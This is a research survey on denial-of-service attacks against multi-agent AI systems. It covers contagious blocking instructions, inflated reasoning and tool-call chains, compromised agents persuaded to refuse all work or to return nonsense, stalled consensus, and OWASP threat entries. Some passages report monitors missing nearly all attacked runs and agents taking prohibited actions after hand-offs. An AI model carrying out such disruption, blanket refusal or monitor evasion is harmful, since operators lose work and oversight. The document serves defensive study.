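CORBA blocked more agents than the older attack in all 20 combinations of model and topology. The star was the worst affected topology for three of the four models, but for GPT-4o mini the cycle was slightly worse. The share of agents blocked varied most in the tree, from 57% with GPT-4 to 92% with Gemini. The random graph looks safest, but that may be because the attack could not reach some of its agents, which had no path from the entry agent.

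The older attack peaked after one turn in every topology. Zhou and colleagues take this to mean that it reached only the entry agent's direct neighbours. Arithmetic supports this for most of the topologies. They do not give the number of agents in this test, but every percentage is a multiple of 1/60, which fits ten runs with six agents. If an attack enters a six-agent chain at a random agent and blocks only that agent and its neighbours, it blocks 44% of the agents on average, and the measured range was 43–47%. In a cycle the same calculation gives 50%, close to the measured 52–57%.

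In the star, an attack limited to neighbours would again block 44% of the agents on average, because it blocks all six if it enters at the centre but only two if it enters anywhere else. Zhou and colleagues measured 72–85%. Either the attack entered at the centre more often than chance would predict, or the central agent passed on the older instruction after all. If the attack did enter at the centre more often, that would also explain part of CORBA's high figure for the star. Even then, blocking 92–98% of a six-agent star would require each link to pass the instruction on at least nine times in ten, if links do so independently.

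In a third test, six agents talked with no fixed topology. The test covered seven models, including Llama 3.1 70B and Gemma 2 27B, and CORBA blocked nearly all of the agents within 20 turns.

The study reports an average success rate of 85% across the two frameworks. The true average is probably a little lower, because the 24 broadcast settings average 78% and the 20 topology settings 83%. Few settings met the formal definition of a blocked system in every run. Among the broadcast settings, only the three-agent systems with GPT-4o mini reached 100%. In every other broadcast setting, at least one agent kept working in at least one run.

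### From blocked agents to lost work

All the work can be lost even when the share of blocked agents is low, as with the single verification agent, but a high share can overstate the loss. If ten agents answer the same question independently and nine get stuck, the share is 90%, yet the tenth can still give the answer. CORBA's tests cannot show which case is more typical because the agents had no task to complete. The preprint describes them as interacting freely, as if in a simulated society.

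The comparison that Yang and colleagues recommend also leads to different conclusions about blocked agents and lost work. Without links between agents, CORBA would block only the entry agent, so the spread clearly depends on interaction. The lost work may not depend on it, because a workflow without spare agents stops as soon as one agent is blocked.

Free conversation also lacks the message formats, fixed recipients and caps on the number of turns that restrict contagion in a typical workflow. Suppose the invoice company's orchestrator is an ordinary program that accepts only "accept" or "reject" from the verification agent. The program would discard a blocking instruction, so the other agents would never see it, though the invoice would still go unpaid. CORBA's figures therefore probably overstate how far a blocking instruction would spread in a tightly structured workflow. They are more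 relevant to systems whose agents pass free text to one another.

The description of an agent's role also affects whether an attack succeeds. In *ACIArena*, An, Li and colleagues (2026) reran CORBA while changing both the topology and the description of each agent's job. The three descriptions, for a fact-checker, a mathematician and a software reviewer, did not mention attacks. In the same topology, CORBA succeeded almost every time with one description and largely failed with another. No topology was consistently safer than the rest, so the order in the table above, with the star at the top, may not carry over to agents with other roles.

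An and colleagues also measured how well multi-agent systems complete real tasks when an attacker has some access to the system. Their benchmark pairs problems in mathematics, programming, science and medicine with attacks on six existing multi-agent systems, and one group of attacks aims to disrupt the work. With GPT-4o mini, MetaGPT, which assigns agents the roles of a software team, solved 51% of the programming problems normally and 5% under these attacks. AutoGen dropped from 51% to 4%. AgentVerse, whose agents include a critic, dropped less, from 58% to 35%. The damage was much smaller in medicine, where AgentVerse went from 57% to 54%. An and colleagues suggest that code is especially vulnerable because small changes can break it and malicious instructions are easier to hide in it.

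An operator would care more about these losses than about a count of blocked agents, but blocking is not their only cause. The disruption attacks include misleading information as well as messages that lead agents to refuse all further work. A system that gives wrong answers would score as badly as one that gives none.

Camel shows most clearly how much the setting matters. In CORBA's ten-agent broadcast test with GPT-4o mini, the attack blocked 92% of the agents in Camel and 79% in AutoGen. In An and colleagues' benchmark, which ran Camel with its own task procedure and a critic whose messages go one way, disruption attacks succeeded less often against Camel than against AutoGen in all four subjects. Camel solved only 14% of the programming problems even without an attack, and An and colleagues note that the same weakness may have kept it from carrying out the injected instructions.

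### Newer models

The models in *Breaking Agents* date from 2023 or earlier, and most of CORBA's from 2023 and 2024. An and colleagues also used older models, GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-7B, because GPT-5 and Gemini 3 cost too much to run. In their disruption tests, the more capable models were easier to attack, whereas in *Breaking Agents* GPT-4 resisted the loop better than GPT-3.5 Turbo. A contagious instruction may even work better on a capable model, since an agent has to follow and reproduce it accurately, but neither study tested that explanation.

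The closest test on newer models uses a different attack. Malla and Siby (2026), in *From Monoliths to Swarms*, built a web assistant from seven agents in CrewAI, a framework in which agents can delegate tasks to one another. A user asks the assistant to read customer reviews before buying a product. The attacker controls some of the web pages the agents visit but none of the agents, and tries to make two agents hand a task back and forth until CrewAI stops the run with an error. The attack has no effect on a single agent, which has no other agent to delegate to, so it counts as a true multi-agent failure by Yang and colleagues' test.

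Malla and Siby ran the attack 36 times on each of four models. It crashed 83% of runs with GPT-5.2, 69% with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 50% with GPT-5.4 and none with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Each successful attack ended the user's task, so these rates measure lost work directly, unlike CORBA's.

A third of the runs used ordinary instructions, a third added security warnings, and a third turned on a CrewAI mode in which agents plan before they act. The warnings cut the attack's success rate from 100% to 8% for Sonnet 4.5, but only from 83% to 67% for GPT-5.2 and from 58% to 42% for GPT-5.4. Each model had 12 runs per condition, so the two smaller drops are two runs each and could be chance. Planning did not help, as the rate stayed at 100% for Sonnet 4.5, rose to 100% for GPT-5.2 and was 50% for GPT-5.4.

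Sonnet 4.6 warned the user about a suspicious request in 92% of its runs and never reached the page that sets off the loop. But in every run without the added warnings, it revealed its role in the system to the attacker's first page. Malla and Siby suspect that a less obvious second step using that information might have worked. The other models rarely gave a warning, whether or not the attack succeeded, so an operator would have seen only a software error.

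These results do not show whether CORBA would work on the same models. The loop involves two agents and ends in a crash, so nothing spreads to the other agents. The crash also depends on how CrewAI handles unfinished delegations, and a change to the framework might prevent it for every model. Malla and Siby tested one arrangement of agents, and they expect the rates to shift as models change.

Wu, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems*, found that agents took prohibited actions in 0–5% of normal tasks, but in 40–95% of cases when they inherited a half-finished attempt from another agent. The experiment covered a single hand-off and did not involve blocking. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (2026) uses a simple threshold, under which an instruction can keep spreading only if the number of agents that read each message, multiplied by the chance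 that a reader obeys it and passes it on, is greater than one. At published success rates for strong attacks on current frontier models, two readers per message are enough. However, those rates measure whether an agent obeyed an injected instruction, and an agent can obey without passing it on.

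## Experiments in which one agent slows the workflow

A slowed agent still gives the right answer but takes too long or uses too many resources to reach it. This makes the attack harder to notice from the agent's output than one that blocks the agent from giving useful answers.

A correct answer can still be useless, because a workflow also has limits on time, calls and money. Invoices, for example, have due dates. Model providers also usually set a quota, a maximum number of calls or tokens per period, and the invoice company's six agents would probably share one. Suppose the quota allows 10,000 model calls a day, and the company processes 400 invoices using ten calls each, two of them from the verification agent. That takes 4,000 calls. If an attacker makes the verification agent use 40 calls per invoice instead of two, each invoice takes 48 calls and the quota runs out after 208 invoices,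 even though every verdict so far is correct. The other five agents then stop too, although nobody has attacked them. If the company has no quota and pays per call, the work continues until the budget runs out or somebody looks at the bill.

### From sponge examples to tool chains

Researchers first studied such attacks on single neural networks. Shumailov, Zhao and colleagues (2021) searched for inputs, which they called sponge examples, that make a network use far more time and energy than usual. Some chips save energy by skipping multiplications by zero, so an input that leaves few zeros inside the network takes more energy to process. Time and energy use also rise with the number of tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. According to Gu and colleagues, sponge examples raised the time and energy used by language models about thirtyfold, had less effect on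 image models, and made one translation system take six seconds instead of a millisecond. A later attempt to reproduce the original results failed, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

A language model writes one token at a time until it produces a marker that ends the text, so an input that delays the marker makes the model write more. In NMTSloth, an attack on machine translation, changing a single character or token raised processing time by 85% to 3,153%. The increase could be so large because most translation models are set to allow outputs far longer than a normal translation. Of 1,455 public models, 1,370 allowed 500 to 600 tokens.

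Reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer, can also waste effort on steps that the user never reads. OverThink put decoy problems into public material that such a model consults. The model worked through the decoys and still answered the user's question correctly, with up to 46 times the usual overhead, or up to 7.8 times when the decoys fitted the topic.

These attacks lengthen a single reply, which operators can cap. But an agent calls its model repeatedly, so a cap of $M$ tokens per reply still allows up to $nM$ tokens over $n$ calls. Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) compare these two limits in *Beyond Max Tokens* to explain why an attacker gains more from an agent's tool calls than from a single prompt. The loops in *Breaking Agents* also added calls, but they often made the agent fail its task, which somebody would notice.

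### Reasoning-level denial of service

*OTora* defines reasoning-level denial of service as an attack that leaves an agent's work correct but inflates its reasoning or tool use until it exceeds a limit on time or cost. It counts an early failure as a success for the defence, because a wrong action often triggers a refusal or an early stop, which saves computing time. That makes sense for an operator worried about computing costs, but less sense for a workflow, because a verification agent that gives up early produces no verdict and the invoice goes unpaid.

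The experiments used three agents. One shopped in WebShop, a simulated online store where an agent finds and buys an item that fits a customer's request. The other two, one for email and one for operating a computer, were given tasks from InjecAgent, a benchmark for attacks that arrive through tools. In the attack, the agent opened a page that the attacker controlled, and the page's content led it into long reasoning. That content stayed in the agent's history, so it lengthened later steps too. The table gives the time per task with and without the attack.

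| Model | Shopping agent | Email agent | Computer-operating agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 18 s → 170 s | 17 s → 182 s | 20 s → 200 s |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 30 s → 325 s | 30 s → 335 s | 38 s → 360 s |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 28 s → 310 s | 28 s → 320 s | 34 s → 345 s |

The attack made the agents 9.4 to 11.4 times slower, and at least ten times slower in seven of the nine settings. Accuracy was between 91% and 96% without the attack. Under attack it stayed the same or rose by up to two points, probably because of noise. A shopping run counted as accurate if the agent chose the intended item and tried to buy it, so a company that tracked only correct purchases would have seen nothing unusual.

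Accuracy held up partly because the researchers selected for it. They scored candidate content on how much reasoning it caused, whether the task result was still correct, and how consistent the effect was. A variant that did not depend on the agent's task usually caused more reasoning, but agents took up its content less often, and in the worst case accuracy fell from 91% to 86%.

These times apply only once the agent has opened the attacker's page, which an outsider may find hard to arrange. When the researchers had full access to the model's internals and planted the trigger in material the agent read, the agent opened the page in 91–95% of cases. With only an ordinary customer's access, the rate was 42–58%. After opening the page, the agent took up the content in 73–92% of cases. *OTora* multiplies the opening and uptake rates to estimate overall success, which for GPT-3.5 Turbo is 48%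 for the shopping agent and 32% for the computer-operating agent. An attacker who already steers the agent can skip the first step, so the low rates for outsiders offer little reassurance once an agent is compromised.

The attack was also cheap to prepare. Finding a way to make the GPT-3.5 Turbo shopping agent open the page cost $9.75. Developing the content took half an hour and just under 20 million tokens, which would cost $10 to $30 at the same prices.

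The same method made the visible reasoning of GPT-3.5 Turbo five to six times as long, and that of the two larger models nine to eleven times as long. This is some evidence that better models are no safer, but it comes from only three models, the newest from 2025.

### Tool calls that multiply the cost

In *Beyond Max Tokens*, the attacker controls a tool but does not change the agent or its model. The tool communicates through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to outside services. It eventually returns the right result, but first it leads the agent through a series of long calls. The researchers tested six models, including Llama 3.3 70B, Mistral Large and GLM-4.5-Air, on 464 requests from two tool-use benchmarks, each needing one tool.

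The models wrote an average of between 87 and 1,298 tokens per request without the attack, and between 57,255 and 90,298 under attack. Each reply could be up to 16,384 tokens long, and the comparison attack received six tool calls to match the main one. Six calls allow a maximum of about 98,000 tokens, so the attack reached between 58% and 92% of that limit.

The headline figure, a 658-fold increase in output, came from Mistral Large on one of the benchmarks, where it normally wrote 87 tokens but wrote 57,255 under attack. Seed-32B wrote the most under attack, 90,298 tokens, but its output rose only 95-fold because it normally wrote 950. The multiplier therefore depends heavily on how short the normal answer is. Gu and colleagues similarly argue that when an attack runs up to a configured limit, the ratio depends largely on the configuration.

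The 658-fold increase costs little. At the price *OTora* uses for GPT-3.5 Turbo, $1.50 per million output tokens, 57,255 tokens cost under nine cents, so the invoice company would pay an extra $34 a day for 400 invoices. *SkillBloat* (2026) found smaller multipliers but a larger bill. It tested coding agents that load "skills", reusable instructions for particular jobs, after an attacker had tampered with one. The best attack found for each task increased token use by an average factor of 5.4 to 10.2, depending on the agent and model. On one very simple task, OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 cost $5.41 instead of $0.21. At 400 tasks a day, that 26-fold increase would raise the daily bill from $84 to $2,164.

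Counting output tokens also leaves out part of the cost. An agent's earlier calls and their results stay in its history, and the model reads the history again before each new step. *Bounded Autonomy* (2026), a proposal for controlling agents' spending, cites separate work on these recurring charges. Take six calls of 11,000 tokens each, or 66,000 tokens of output. The model rereads the first call's text six times, including once before the final answer, the second call's text five times, and so on, which adds

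$$11{,}000 \times (6+5+4+3+2+1) = 231{,}000$$

tokens of input. At the prices *OTora* uses, the output costs 9.9 cents and the rereading 11.6 cents. *Beyond Max Tokens* treats the growth in input as a secondary effect, but it could more than double the bill unless the provider discounts repeated text, as many do.

The attack disrupted the agent's tasks more than the one in *OTora* did. The researchers counted a run as successful only if the agent both made the long calls and solved the task. Success rates ranged from 76% to 96%, whereas the models solved 84% to 100% of the tasks without the attack. The gap averaged nine percentage points and was 19 at most. Some of the gap may come from runs in which the agent solved the task without making the long calls, so the loss of correct answers could be smaller.

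Safety monitors that reviewed the agents' behaviour flagged fewer than 3% of the attacked runs. The same monitors often caught OverThink, whose decoys look unrelated to the task, whereas the long tool calls in this attack looked like part of the procedure. A cap on tokens or calls limited the cost but did not stop the attack, and attacked runs tended to use everything the cap allowed.

The researchers ran ordinary requests alongside the attack on the same eight-GPU server, which processed them at about half the usual speed. The slowdown ranged from 35% to 66% across models and benchmarks. A server keeps the text of every unfinished request in memory, and the attack raised peak use of that memory from below 1% in most cases to between 35% and 74%. The single-reply version of OverThink had little effect on the other requests. So if a company runs all its agents on its own server, one agent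 caught in a long chain of calls can slow the others without sending them a message.

These experiments ran in a simulator with canned tool replies, so a production system might behave differently. Other researchers have begun to test working agents. *Clawdrain* (2026) studied chains of tool calls in agents built on OpenClaw, an open-source agent program. *LoopTrap* (2026) studied attacks on eight agents' judgement of whether they had finished, and counted extra steps separately from extra tokens. An operator would want both counts, since extra steps use up a call quota and extra tokens use up the budget.

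### One agent or a whole workflow

*OTora*, *Beyond Max Tokens* and *SkillBloat* each measured one agent at a time. *OTora* lists delegation between agents among the channels an attacker could use, but its experiments had no second agent waiting for the first agent's result.

Two other studies measured several agents together. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From Shield to Target*, found that a safety filter shared by all the agents in a workflow can become the bottleneck. One call to the filter took 730.8 seconds, and agents that had received nothing malicious waited between 113 and 146 seconds. In *Mobius Injection*, one message sets off repeated activity across a network of agents. Gu and colleagues report that it multiplied the calls made by a single agent by up to 51 and, across several agents, multiplied the 95th-percentile response time, within which 95% of requests finish, by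 up to 229. These are peak figures, and they describe delay rather than the number of jobs that failed.

How far the single-agent results carry over to a workflow depends on whether the other agents have to wait for the slowed agent, as they do in the invoice system, and on how busy that agent is. If the verification agent became 10.8 times slower, as the Llama shopping agent did, it would need 10.8 minutes for each invoice while a new one arrived every 3.6 minutes. The eighth invoice would be the first to miss the one-hour target, and the agent could check only 133 of the day's 400 invoices. If the company received only 100 invoices a day, spread evenly, no queue would form and the attack would have little effect.

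Existing time limits can also change the result. If the orchestrator stops waiting for a check after ten minutes, a check that takes 10.8 minutes yields no verdict, so it no longer matters that the researchers' attack preserves correct answers. An attacker could avoid this by staying just under the limit, but would need to know the timing. In the single-agent experiments, the researchers could see how long each run took, but an outsider attacking a workflow may have to guess.

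The harmful content also has to reach the agent intact. *OTora* notes that agents often shorten or summarise long material to fit their limits, which can break up an attacker's text. A workflow adds more such steps. In the invoice system, the extraction agent passes on a few fields from each invoice, so a long passage hidden in the document might slow extraction but would probably never reach verification. To slow verification, an attacker would do better to use a contract that the verification agent reads directly or a tool that it calls.

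An attack on costs spreads to the other agents only through something they share, such as a quota, a budget, a server or a safety filter. If each agent has its own allowance, a runaway verification agent exhausts only its own. The company still loses the verdicts, but intake and extraction can continue. The effect on agents that share a server also depends on how the attacker loads the server. In the research on Fill and Squeeze, an attack described by Gu and colleagues, longer outputs alone did less damage than direct pressure on the server's memory and its scheduler, the program that decides which request to process next.

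These conditions mostly suggest that a single-agent test overstates the effect on a workflow, but it can also understate it. AESOP, another attack that Gu and colleagues describe, targets pipelines in which one model's output determines which later models run and how much work they get. Attacking only the most vulnerable model increased the pipeline's computation 117-fold. With the same inputs and budget, targeting the path through the pipeline that required the most computation increased it 2,407-fold. AESOP's pipelines contained models rather than agents, but an orchestrator also uses one agent's output to decide what the others do. For example, a compromised intake agent that labelled every invoice as disputed might send each one through the company's longest series of checks, even if every agent doing the checks worked normally.

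## Experiments in which one agent spoils the shared result

A workflow that loses a required step can fail even though every agent runs at normal speed. One agent can cause this by refusing its part of the job, contradicting the others or handing over faulty work.

### A wrong result or no result

Faulty work from one agent can harm correctness or availability, depending on whether a later check catches it. Suppose an attacker steers the extraction agent into supplying the wrong bank details for a supplier. If the verification agent misses the error, the company pays the wrong account, which is a failure of correctness. If it catches the error but the workflow can't get the right details from somewhere else, the supplier goes unpaid, which is a failure of availability.

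A refusal harms only availability, because it contains no false answer to act on. The effect of a contradiction depends on the orchestrator. If two agents report different amounts for one invoice, the orchestrator can hold the payment or choose an amount, which may be wrong.

The kind of damage also affects whether anyone notices it. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Messages Go Wrong*, ran agent workflows more than 29,000 times, in most cases deliberately losing, delaying or altering a message between agents. They were studying unreliable communication, not attacks. They called a failure silent if the workflow carried on with no immediate sign of trouble. None of the failures was silent when the final handoff of evidence went missing, but 76.2% were when it arrived with parts missing. An operator who watches only for missing messages would overlook most failures caused by incomplete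 ones.

### Spreading a refusal from one agent

He, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Red-Teaming LLM Multi-Agent Systems via Communication Attacks*, tried to make a group of agents refuse every question. The attacker controls the messages one agent receives, but not the agent itself. An outside language model intercepts these messages and sends the agent instructions that fit the conversation. After each exchange, the model assesses how well its last instructions worked and revises them. The attacker knows the group's task but not its topology or which models it uses, and cannot change the targeted agent's role, its tools or any other communication link.

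The agents ran on GPT-4o in AutoGen and Camel. They answered biology and physics questions and solved two sets of programming problems. An attack succeeded if the group's final answer amounted to a refusal to help. The table gives the average success rate over the four sets, with the range in brackets.

| Topology | AutoGen | Camel |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of three agents | 90% (86–96%) | 94% (85–99%) |
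| Mesh of three agents | 90% (87–95%) | 91% (75–97%) |
| Tree of six agents | 83% (74–94%) | 83% (70–93%) |
| Four agents with random links | 78% (66–89%) | 78% (64–96%) |

Group size may explain some of the differences, since the victim is one of three agents in the chain but only one of six in the tree.

In the mesh, discussion gave the group some protection against wrong answers but hardly any against refusals. On the biology questions, the attacker made the AutoGen agents alter their answers 44% of the time and refuse 95% of the time. The other two agents had received nothing directly from the attacker, and a separate model read the whole discussion before giving the final answer. He et al. suggest that agents are easy to persuade to refuse. Even their least persuasive attacker succeeded in 71–82% of cases on the biology questions, and the most persuasive in 93–97%.

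The experiments also covered two complete software-writing systems, but there the attack only tried to insert unwanted code. It succeeded at least 76% of the time against MetaGPT, whose agents work in a chain. In ChatDev, it never succeeded through the agents playing the chief executive and the chief product officer, but it succeeded in 45–69% of cases through the two agents that took part in the coding. ChatDev fixes a goal and an expected output for each phase, which leaves less room for irrelevant instructions. This might also stop a refusal from spreading, but the phase in which an agent refused would still lack its output.

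These rates may understate the danger from a compromised agent, because an attacker who already steers an agent doesn't have to persuade it. Interception also requires access to the link between agents, and signed messages would expose the tampering but not a steered agent.

### One agent that returns nonsense

Kavathekar, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *TAMAS*, put the fault in the agent itself. Their benchmark covers education, law, finance, healthcare and news. Each field has a team of four specialised agents with simulated tools, and each type of attack has 50 test cases. To model a single compromised agent, the researchers add malicious instructions $\delta_j$ to the standing instructions $p_j$ of agent $j$ and leave the others alone, so the team of $n$ agents runs on

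$$\{p_1, \dots, p_j + \delta_j, \dots, p_n\}.$$

In one version of this attack, a "Byzantine agent" returns false, arbitrary or empty results. The term is narrower here than in distributed computing. The attack counts as a success if the output is misleading or the task fails, so the score mixes correctness with availability.

Seven models, including GPT-4o, Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.1 8B, ran in all five of the benchmark's arrangements. The table gives the Byzantine agent's success rate for these seven.

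| Framework | Coordination | Average | Range across models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen | Central orchestrator | 43% | 20–60% |
| AutoGen | Fixed order of turns | 50% | 26–66% |
| AutoGen | Agents choose who goes next | 51% | 28–70% |
| CrewAI | Central orchestrator | 49% | 34–62% |
| CrewAI | Fixed order of turns | 58% | 40–84% |

The central orchestrator did somewhat better in both frameworks, although Kavathekar and colleagues warn that it is a single point of failure. CrewAI had a better overall safety score than AutoGen across the benchmark's six types of attack, but it did worse on this attack when both used the same kind of coordination. An overall safety score can therefore hide a weakness in availability.

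It is hard to tell how many of these failures the compromised agent caused. Without any attack, GPT-4o agents made 79% of the necessary tool calls under AutoGen's orchestrator and only 49% when they took turns in a fixed order, so some tasks would probably have failed anyway. Another source of uncertainty is that a language model judged whether each attack had succeeded. Measured against human reviewers on the Byzantine cases, its F1 score (which penalises both missed and false detections) was 80%.

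Two agents with similar jobs that deliberately gave conflicting results did less damage than the Byzantine agent, which produced nonsense. Averaged over ten models, the conflicting agents' attack succeeded in 10% of cases under AutoGen's orchestrator, 23% with a fixed order of turns and 14% when agents chose who went next. The Byzantine agent's attack succeeded in 44% to 47% of cases on average for the same models.

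Kavathekar and colleagues also tested an agent that argued for the attacker's aims but did not act on them. It failed in every setting, whereas persuasion clearly helped the attacker who intercepted messages. That attacker may have done better because it adapted its arguments after each exchange.

### Subtle errors and a reviewing agent

In *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024) studied mistakes that are harder for other agents to spot than nonsense. They introduced one faulty agent at a time, using two methods. One rewrites the agent's role description so that the agent makes subtle errors while appearing to do its job. The other intercepts the agent's messages and inserts errors, by default in a fifth of the lines of every message.

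The researchers tested six existing systems on programming, arithmetic, translation and text evaluation, using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance dropped by 23.7% in linear systems, where work passes one way down a chain, by 10.5% in flat systems, where agents talk to one another without a leader, and by 5.5% in hierarchical systems, where a higher-level agent oversees others. The 5.5% figure is uncertain, because the paper's conclusion gives the hierarchical drop as 12.1% and 9.2% for the two methods. But the ranking of the three structures was the same for both methods and both models.

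The drop also varied with the type of work, from 4.7% in translation to 22.6% in programming. An and colleagues' benchmark showed a similar gap between programming and medicine. A slightly wrong translation is still of some use, but a program that fails its tests may be worth no more than a missing one.

In three of the six systems, programming results improved when the share of faulty lines in a message rose from 40% to 60%, because the other agents noticed the errors and asked for corrections. In some cases, this also led them to fix an older mistake.

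Huang and colleagues then added a reviewing agent, the Inspector, which intercepts every message and corrects any errors it finds. They tested it on the programming problems with Self-collaboration, a linear system of three agents that normally scored 76.2. With a rewritten agent, the score fell to 43.3 and the Inspector raised it to 74.4, recovering 95% of the loss. With errors inserted into messages, the score fell to 40.9 and the Inspector raised it to 67.7, recovering 76%. The researchers also tried telling each agent to challenge the others' work. Combined with the Inspector, this recovered 96% of the loss from the rewritten agent and 93% of the loss from the inserted errors.

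The Inspector probably did so well because the programming problems are self-contained, so any capable model can solve them from the problem statement. In the invoice system, a reviewer might see that the verification agent's reasons for rejecting an invoice make no sense, but it couldn't supply the correct verdict without its own access to the contract and the purchase order.

### Groups that cannot agree

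Some workflows leave agents to reach agreement among themselves, and recent experiments suggest that agents are bad at this even without an attacker. Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Can AI Agents Agree?*, gave each agent a random whole number between 0 and 50. The agents exchanged proposals and reasons in rounds, and had to agree on one of the starting numbers. None had a reason to prefer any particular number. A run ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds.

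In 600 runs without an attacker, only 41.6% of the groups reached a valid agreement. The success rate was 67.4% with the larger model, Qwen3-14B, and 15.8% with the smaller Qwen3-8B. It fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Warning the agents in their instructions that malicious agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4% to 59.1%, although no malicious agents were present.

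Berdoz and colleagues added between one and four attackers to eight honest Qwen3-14B agents. The success rate collapsed with just one attacker. Failed groups usually ran out of rounds rather than settling on a bad number, so the attack affected availability far more than correctness. The attackers were fairly weak, since they had to send everyone the same message and could not block other agents' messages. The study tested one attack strategy, with only 25 runs per setting.

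With one attacker among nine agents, the eight honest agents could have cast the six votes needed to end the run, so the voting rule alone does not explain the stalls. But their instructions required all agents to propose the same number to win. Since the honest agents could not tell who the attacker was, one dissenter may have been enough to keep them talking.

Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, compared a similar game with the $3f+1$ rule. They used fifteen honest agents running Llama 3.2 3B, a group that should tolerate up to seven attackers under the rule. Agreement often failed with far fewer. In one set of ten trials, seven groups agreed without an attacker and only one did with two attackers. The results varied a good deal, and two attackers made no difference at a lower randomness setting. The theory promises only that a suitable procedure exists, so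 these failures don't contradict it. Agents that follow a general instruction to agree aren't necessarily following that procedure.

An ordinary program that filtered each agent's incoming messages fixed most of this. It discarded the few highest and lowest numbers, and success rose to about 100%. It even helped groups without an attacker, raising success from 60% to 100% in one test. But the attackers in these tests pushed towards the extremes, and Anand and Pappas note that an attacker that stayed within the honest range could evade the filter. The filter also needs answers that a program can sort, so it would not work on six reviews of a contract.

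When agents answer in words, someone has to judge the quality of the answers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) tested groups of four strong agents, two weaker ones and one adversary. An earlier method gives more weight to agents that report high confidence, so the adversary always reported complete confidence. On 30 commonsense questions, the strong agents, which ran on GPT-5, got 83–85% right before discussion and 17–39% after it, depending on the topology, with the mesh worst. Lee and colleagues then had each agent score the answers it received and discard up to three that it rated below its own. With this change, the strong agents finished at 78–82% in all three topologies. The attack made answers wrong but did not stop the groups from answering, so it is a failure of correctness. It also shows that an attacker can exploit a rule for settling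 disagreements.

### Which structures held up

The studies seem to disagree about which structure is safest.

| Study | Problem | Held up best | Held up worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | One agent persuaded to refuse | Random links | Chain and mesh |
| Kavathekar and colleagues | One agent returns nonsense | Central orchestrator | Fixed order of turns, in CrewAI |
| Huang and colleagues | One agent makes subtle errors | Hierarchical | Linear |
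| *When Messages Go Wrong* | Lost, late or altered messages | Flat | Sequential and hierarchical |

The findings conflict most on hierarchies. Huang and colleagues found them the most resilient, but in *When Messages Go Wrong* the hierarchical workflow completed only 3.2% of tasks when a message failed, compared with 3.3% for the sequential workflow and 53.0% for the flat one.

Much of this comes from how the two studies use the names. In Huang and colleagues' hierarchies, several agents work on the same problem and a higher-level agent compares their answers. The hierarchy in the other study has one supervisor and one worker, so the supervisor has no second answer to compare. That study's flat workflow is a chain with an extra link that sends the worker's evidence directly to the deciding agent. In both studies, the more robust structure gave the final decision more than one source. The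 extra link raised success by about 66 percentage points when the last handoff went missing, but by less than one point when the failure came before the worker had sent its evidence.

The flat workflow delivers two copies of one worker's evidence, so it can survive a broken link or a verifier that never replies, but an attacker who steers the worker spoils both copies. Agents that solve the problem separately offer some protection against that attacker too, as long as the same poisoned document doesn't mislead them all.

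Information from a second source can also be lost when results are merged. *AgentCollabBench* (2026) tested how well information is preserved as it passes between agents. Where several branches merged, the combined response often lacked information that had arrived through only one of them. Structures that sent information directly to the agents that needed it behaved differently from chains, trees and merging branches, and structure had about as large an effect as the choice of model.

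Some workflows recovered without a second source because an agent could look up the data again. In one group of website administration tasks in *When Messages Go Wrong*, 110 matched runs lost a result on its way back from a tool. In 82 of these runs, the agents later received another table of data, and 74 of the 82 succeeded. The 28 runs in which the agents received no other table all failed.

The faulty agent's position also matters. In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) planted a false claim in star-shaped systems. When it started at the centre, all agents adopted it in both LangGraph, a framework for building workflows, and CrewAI. When it started at a worker, 9.7% adopted it in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. Huang and colleagues found that errors in an agent that hands out tasks did more harm than errors in one that carries them out. The good results for hierarchies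 therefore depend on an honest agent at the top. CORBA also blocked a larger share of agents in stars than in most other topologies, so a central agent can limit errors from below and still be an effective route for a blocking instruction.

Xie and colleagues found that the claim reached every agent in five of the six frameworks they tested, including some with a reviewer or quality-assurance role. The difference in tasks may explain why the Inspector succeeded. A reviewer can find a bug by reading the code, but the false claim was a plausible, outdated notice about a change of data source, which no agent could check from the conversation alone.

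The invoice company's star-shaped workflow is closer to the fragile hierarchy than to the resilient ones, because each step has a single worker. A second extraction agent that read every invoice independently would let the orchestrator compare results. The orchestrator would also need a rule for disagreements, because if it held every disputed payment, one steered extraction agent could still stop all of them.

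## Official threat lists and incidents in deployed systems

The experiments show what an attacker could do to test systems. Security organisations publish lists of the threats they expect agents to face, but the best-known lists have no single heading for denial of service through a compromised agent. Incident responders describe what has gone wrong in companies that already use agents. In the best-documented incidents, either an agent disrupted work by accident or an attacker took over an agent to steal something.

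### Where OWASP places the attack

The December 2025 version of OWASP's threat guide numbers its threats T1 to T17. Readers find the relevant ones by answering six questions about their own system, such as whether it uses tools and whether several agents interact. The table shows the entries closest to this attack, in OWASP's wording.

| Entry | OWASP's wording | Scenario in which work stops or slows |
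|---|---|---|
| T4, resource overload | "targets the computational, memory, and service capacities of AI systems" | An agent makes so many outside calls that its quota runs out |
| T6, intent breaking | Attackers "override intended objectives" | Endless self-analysis keeps an agent from deciding anything |
| T9, identity spoofing | Attackers "impersonate AI agents or users to perform unauthorized actions under false identities" | None |
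| T12, communication poisoning | Attackers "manipulate communication channels between AI agents" | Added delays, or artificial disagreements among agents |
| T13, rogue agents | "Malicious or compromised AI agents operate outside normal monitoring boundaries" | Several rogue agents flood the system with task requests |
| T14, human attacks on multi-agent systems | Attackers abuse "trust relationships, and workflow dependencies" | A stream of urgent tasks keeps security agents from real threats |

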